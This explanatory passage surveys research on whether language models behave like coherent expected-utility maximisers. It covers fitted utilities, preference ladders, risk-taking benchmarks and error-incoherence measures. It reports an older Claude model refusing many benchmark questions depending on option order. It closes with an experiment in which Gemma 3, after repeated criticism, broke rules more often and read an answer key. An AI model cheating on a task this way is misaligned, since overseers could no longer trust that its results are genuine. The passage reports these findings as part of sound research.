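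Cancer also shows how one might extrapolate. Elephants don't get far more cancer than humans, even though they have dozens of times as many cells. This is known as *Peto's paradox*. One likely reason is that elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from dividing or makes them die, while humans have one. A theory of how selection adds safeguards as bodies get larger would therefore predict cancer rates better than extrapolating in proportion to the number of cells, which assumes that every cell carries the same risk.

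Nobody has such a theory for the whole range from viruses to societies, and it isn't clear that a single quantity grows steadily across that range. Evolution also selects organisms for survival and reproduction, while developers select AI systems for doing well at tasks. Animals evolved safeguards against cancer because it can kill them before they breed, but training an AI system to write software won't necessarily produce a counterpart to those safeguards. Researchers who start from organisms therefore have to show that the same pressures act on AI, just as those who start from the ideal have to show that training leads to it.

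## What measurements of language models show

Whether training brings AI systems closer to the ideal is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to test it on language models. In an early study, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT budget choices much like those Choi and colleagues gave Dutch households, and found its choices highly consistent. Later studies cover more kinds of choice and much newer models. Their results differ on whether more capable models are closer to the ideal, largely because the studies measure different things.

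### Preferences that fit a utility function

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked each model which state it would prefer. They presented every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

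They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time. "Closer to the ideal" here means that some utility function predicts the model's choices well. It doesn't matter which one.

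By this standard, models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, were closer to the ideal. They had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Their preferences were also less often circular. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all triples would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were.

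The fit determines how far apart the utilities are as well as their order, because a model chooses less consistently between outcomes of similar value. The spacing allows a test of whether a model values a gamble at its expected utility. If the fitted utilities of two outcomes are 0 and 10, an even chance of either should have a utility of 5. The average gap between the fitted and expected utilities of gambles was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chances of each candidate in a future election. This is a stricter test than the consistency index that Choi and colleagues used.

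Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict the utilities from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, and that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. This is some evidence about the models' internal structure, but a network doesn't necessarily use a quantity to make choices just because researchers can predict it from the network's activity. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which leaves many answers that the utilities don't explain.

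In one respect, larger models moved away from the ideal. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. As models grew, a *hyperbolic* discount curve fitted their answers better and an exponential one fitted worse. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a sum by 1 + t/10 if it arrives in t months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it also prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, so it will change its mind if it can choose again after a year. Exponential discounting avoids such reversals. The team always offered the $1,000 immediately, so it inferred the shape of the curve without observing any model reverse a choice.

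### From a fixed set of choices to new ones

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. This is somewhat unfair to Mazeika and colleagues, who tested their fit on choices they had not used to make it. They also fitted only two numbers per outcome, which could not reproduce the preferences across all 124,750 pairs of their 500 outcomes unless those preferences had a good deal of order. But all the choices they tested were among the same 500 outcomes. A language model could rank these consistently and still respond erratically when one of them changes slightly.

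To test this, Ajayi and colleagues built "ladders" from outcomes in the same collection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome by varying a single feature. Human validators checked the ladders and flagged 35 for revision. The researchers then kept the 100 of 146 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, reliably confirmed. They compared each of a ladder's seven steps with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

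A coherent model should choose each step of the ladder at least as often as the step before it. For example, a curve that runs 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% across the seven steps passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 45%. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the share that pass. When the models compared steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so a failure usually conflicts with the model's own judgement of which step is better.

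| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

"Reasoning" means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers. In the GPT-5.4 family, this mattered more than size. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than either of the larger models did without it. The largest model wasn't the most coherent, with or without reasoning. Reasoning doesn't always help, since it lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost nine points.

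The test used by Ajayi and colleagues is so strict that a model with a perfectly stable ranking can fail it by chance if its choices are somewhat noisy, as the fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues allow. If the model's true rates on two successive steps are 50% and 55%, 20 trials of each will show a drop nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers, so chance can't explain all the failures. But they count noise as incoherence if it causes even a small dip, whereas Mazeika and colleagues include noise in their description of a coherent agent.

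The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects all seven steps in favour of the unrelated outcome gets full marks. Those choices can be coherent, since a model may value ending a war more than any improvement in a parrot, but they don't show that the model responds to the improvement. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, and its curves are notably flat on average. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the score but reduced the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend, from 86% to 77% for Nano. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

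Ajayi and colleagues attribute some of the failures to contradictions in human writing, because the models scored much worse on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. This is plausible, but the collection has only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

Even with these reservations, the ladders show, as the fitted utilities could not, that the models respond to improvements in an outcome. A ladder's steps helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. But the models don't respond reliably enough for someone who knows their choices in one case to be sure of their choices in a slightly different one.

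### Preferences or calculations?

A model can also give consistent answers because the question prompts it to calculate. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 imaginary tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They measured the sure amount at which a model stopped gambling, and how much this changed when they rephrased the question, reversed the options or asked again. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a *risk-neutral* chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, gambles when offered a sure 9 and may take a sure 10. Its switching point is therefore about 9.5.

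Among OpenAI's full-sized models, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also generally gave steadier answers, and larger models were steadier within each generation. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because newer models increasingly compute the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased. Results from early models support this explanation, because those models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

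The team then compared older and newer models from seven families in 21 situations, including investing a pension fund and choosing a crop. The story led Claude Sonnet 4 to choose differently than it would have from the numbers alone in 11 situations, GPT-4o in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13. For each of their successors, it did so in at most one. Older models could usually do the arithmetic, but they followed the story instead of the result more often than newer models did. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures are based on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they decided.

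Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to be risk-neutral about money or tokens, so this isn't necessarily movement towards an agent that maximises expected utility. If someone's utility is the square root of the number of tokens she receives, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing is worth only 5 tokens to her, and she is just as rational as a risk-neutral gambler. An ideal pension manager would weigh what a shortfall means for retired teachers. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves point out that GPT-5.6 and similar models take the numbers at face value and ignore diminishing returns.

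Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. The gamble averages 45, and other models chose by comparing such averages. In a reply that the paper quotes, Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, giving as its reasons that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that describes its goals, it chose well by its own standards, although the benchmark records the choice as extreme risk aversion.

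Opus 5 varied more than the other models when only irrelevant details changed. When the same question was repeated, its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable, but its figures show the opposite. A model can therefore be less stable than others and still respond more to relevant changes.

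Expected value doesn't fully describe the stable models either. When the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that average for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 went from giving up about 5% to 15%. Testing these models only with small sums would therefore lead to wrong predictions for large ones. Models were also very stable in scenarios where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, but they did not maximise expected value there. An agent that follows any simple rule will be consistent, even if no ideal agent would follow that rule.

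### Random errors and systematic ones

Another way to measure closeness is to look at mistakes. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal makes the same mistake each time, while an erratic agent makes different ones. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

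error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

On exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, that share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. Their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat more random, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

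A model can be closer to the ideal even though a larger share of its error is random. If a small model has 6 units of systematic error and 4 of random error, 40% of its error is random. If a larger model has 1 and 2, both kinds of error have fallen, but the random share has risen to 67%. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the “Hot Mess” paper and its publicity blur the difference between incoherence in this technical sense, the share of error that is random, and incoherence in the ordinary sense.

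*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a more serious problem with the measure. When each response is a single answer, the random share on a question is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − c)

where m is how often the model gives its most common answer and c how often it gives the correct one. Suppose a model answers B 60% of the time, A 30% and C 10%. If A is correct, the random share is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If B is correct, it is 0.4/0.4, or 100%. The answers scatter in exactly the same way in both cases. Even a model that is right 99 times out of 100 has a random share of 100% on that question. The measure can therefore rise simply because a model gets more questions right. It was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

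The finding about long reasoning doesn't depend on comparing models of different sizes, but it has other possible explanations. Because models reason for longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. The longer answers had more random error, though accuracy differed little. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of error fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning seems to be partly a symptom of mistakes, and a larger budget doesn't by itself make a model more erratic. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments don't settle whether Hägele and colleagues' conclusion is right.

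Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they add that if developers train a system on a badly specified objective, variance and the system's departures from that objective may both shrink as it improves, but the mistake in the objective would remain. Such a system would approach an ideal agent with the wrong goal.

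### Size, reasoning and deliberate training

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale, but the more capable models in their sample had often been trained differently too. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence about size, and their results are mixed. Within each generation, larger GPT models answered questions about gambles more steadily, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse on the ladders than GPT-5.4 Mini. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that *distillation*, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. If so, even comparisons within a family don't isolate the effect of size.

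Reasoning is easier to isolate, because researchers can often switch it on and off in the same model. It usually helps on ladders and gambles. But if a model is coherent only after working through a question, its coherence may come from the procedure it used, and it may use a different procedure for another question. This also helps explain why a model can look almost perfectly rational about tokens but much less so about ladders, which have no expected value to compute.

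Developers can also train for coherence directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that train models to behave the same way when only an irrelevant cue changes, and others that train a stable character. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The contrast between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 also suggests that developers' choices matter, because both are recent and highly capable, yet one responds to the story and the other mostly to the numbers. None of this supports the idea that greater capability alone leads every system to the same ideal. Direct training may produce very coherent models, but developers would have aimed for that coherence and could aim for less.

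### Newer models and longer conversations

The studies cover different generations of models, which may explain some of their disagreement. Anthropic dates the hot-mess research to the summer of 2025, before GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 existed. Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly newer models than Mazeika and colleagues, but used a different test, so their results don't show whether scores on the older measure have kept rising. The newest model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 5.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues left out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused the question about AI autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An ideal agent's behaviour would not depend on that order, but refusals triggered by wording are weak evidence about what the model prefers.

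All these experiments also rely mostly on short, self-contained tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences are only weakly related to what they do as agents. According to studies that Jhaveri and colleagues review, a model's persona drifts over long conversations and long stretches of independent work. A model might therefore have consistent preferences at the start of a session and different, equally consistent ones several hours later. A test that opens a new conversation for every question would not detect this change.

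In preliminary experiments, Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly told Google's Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own worked solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even after the same repeated rejections.
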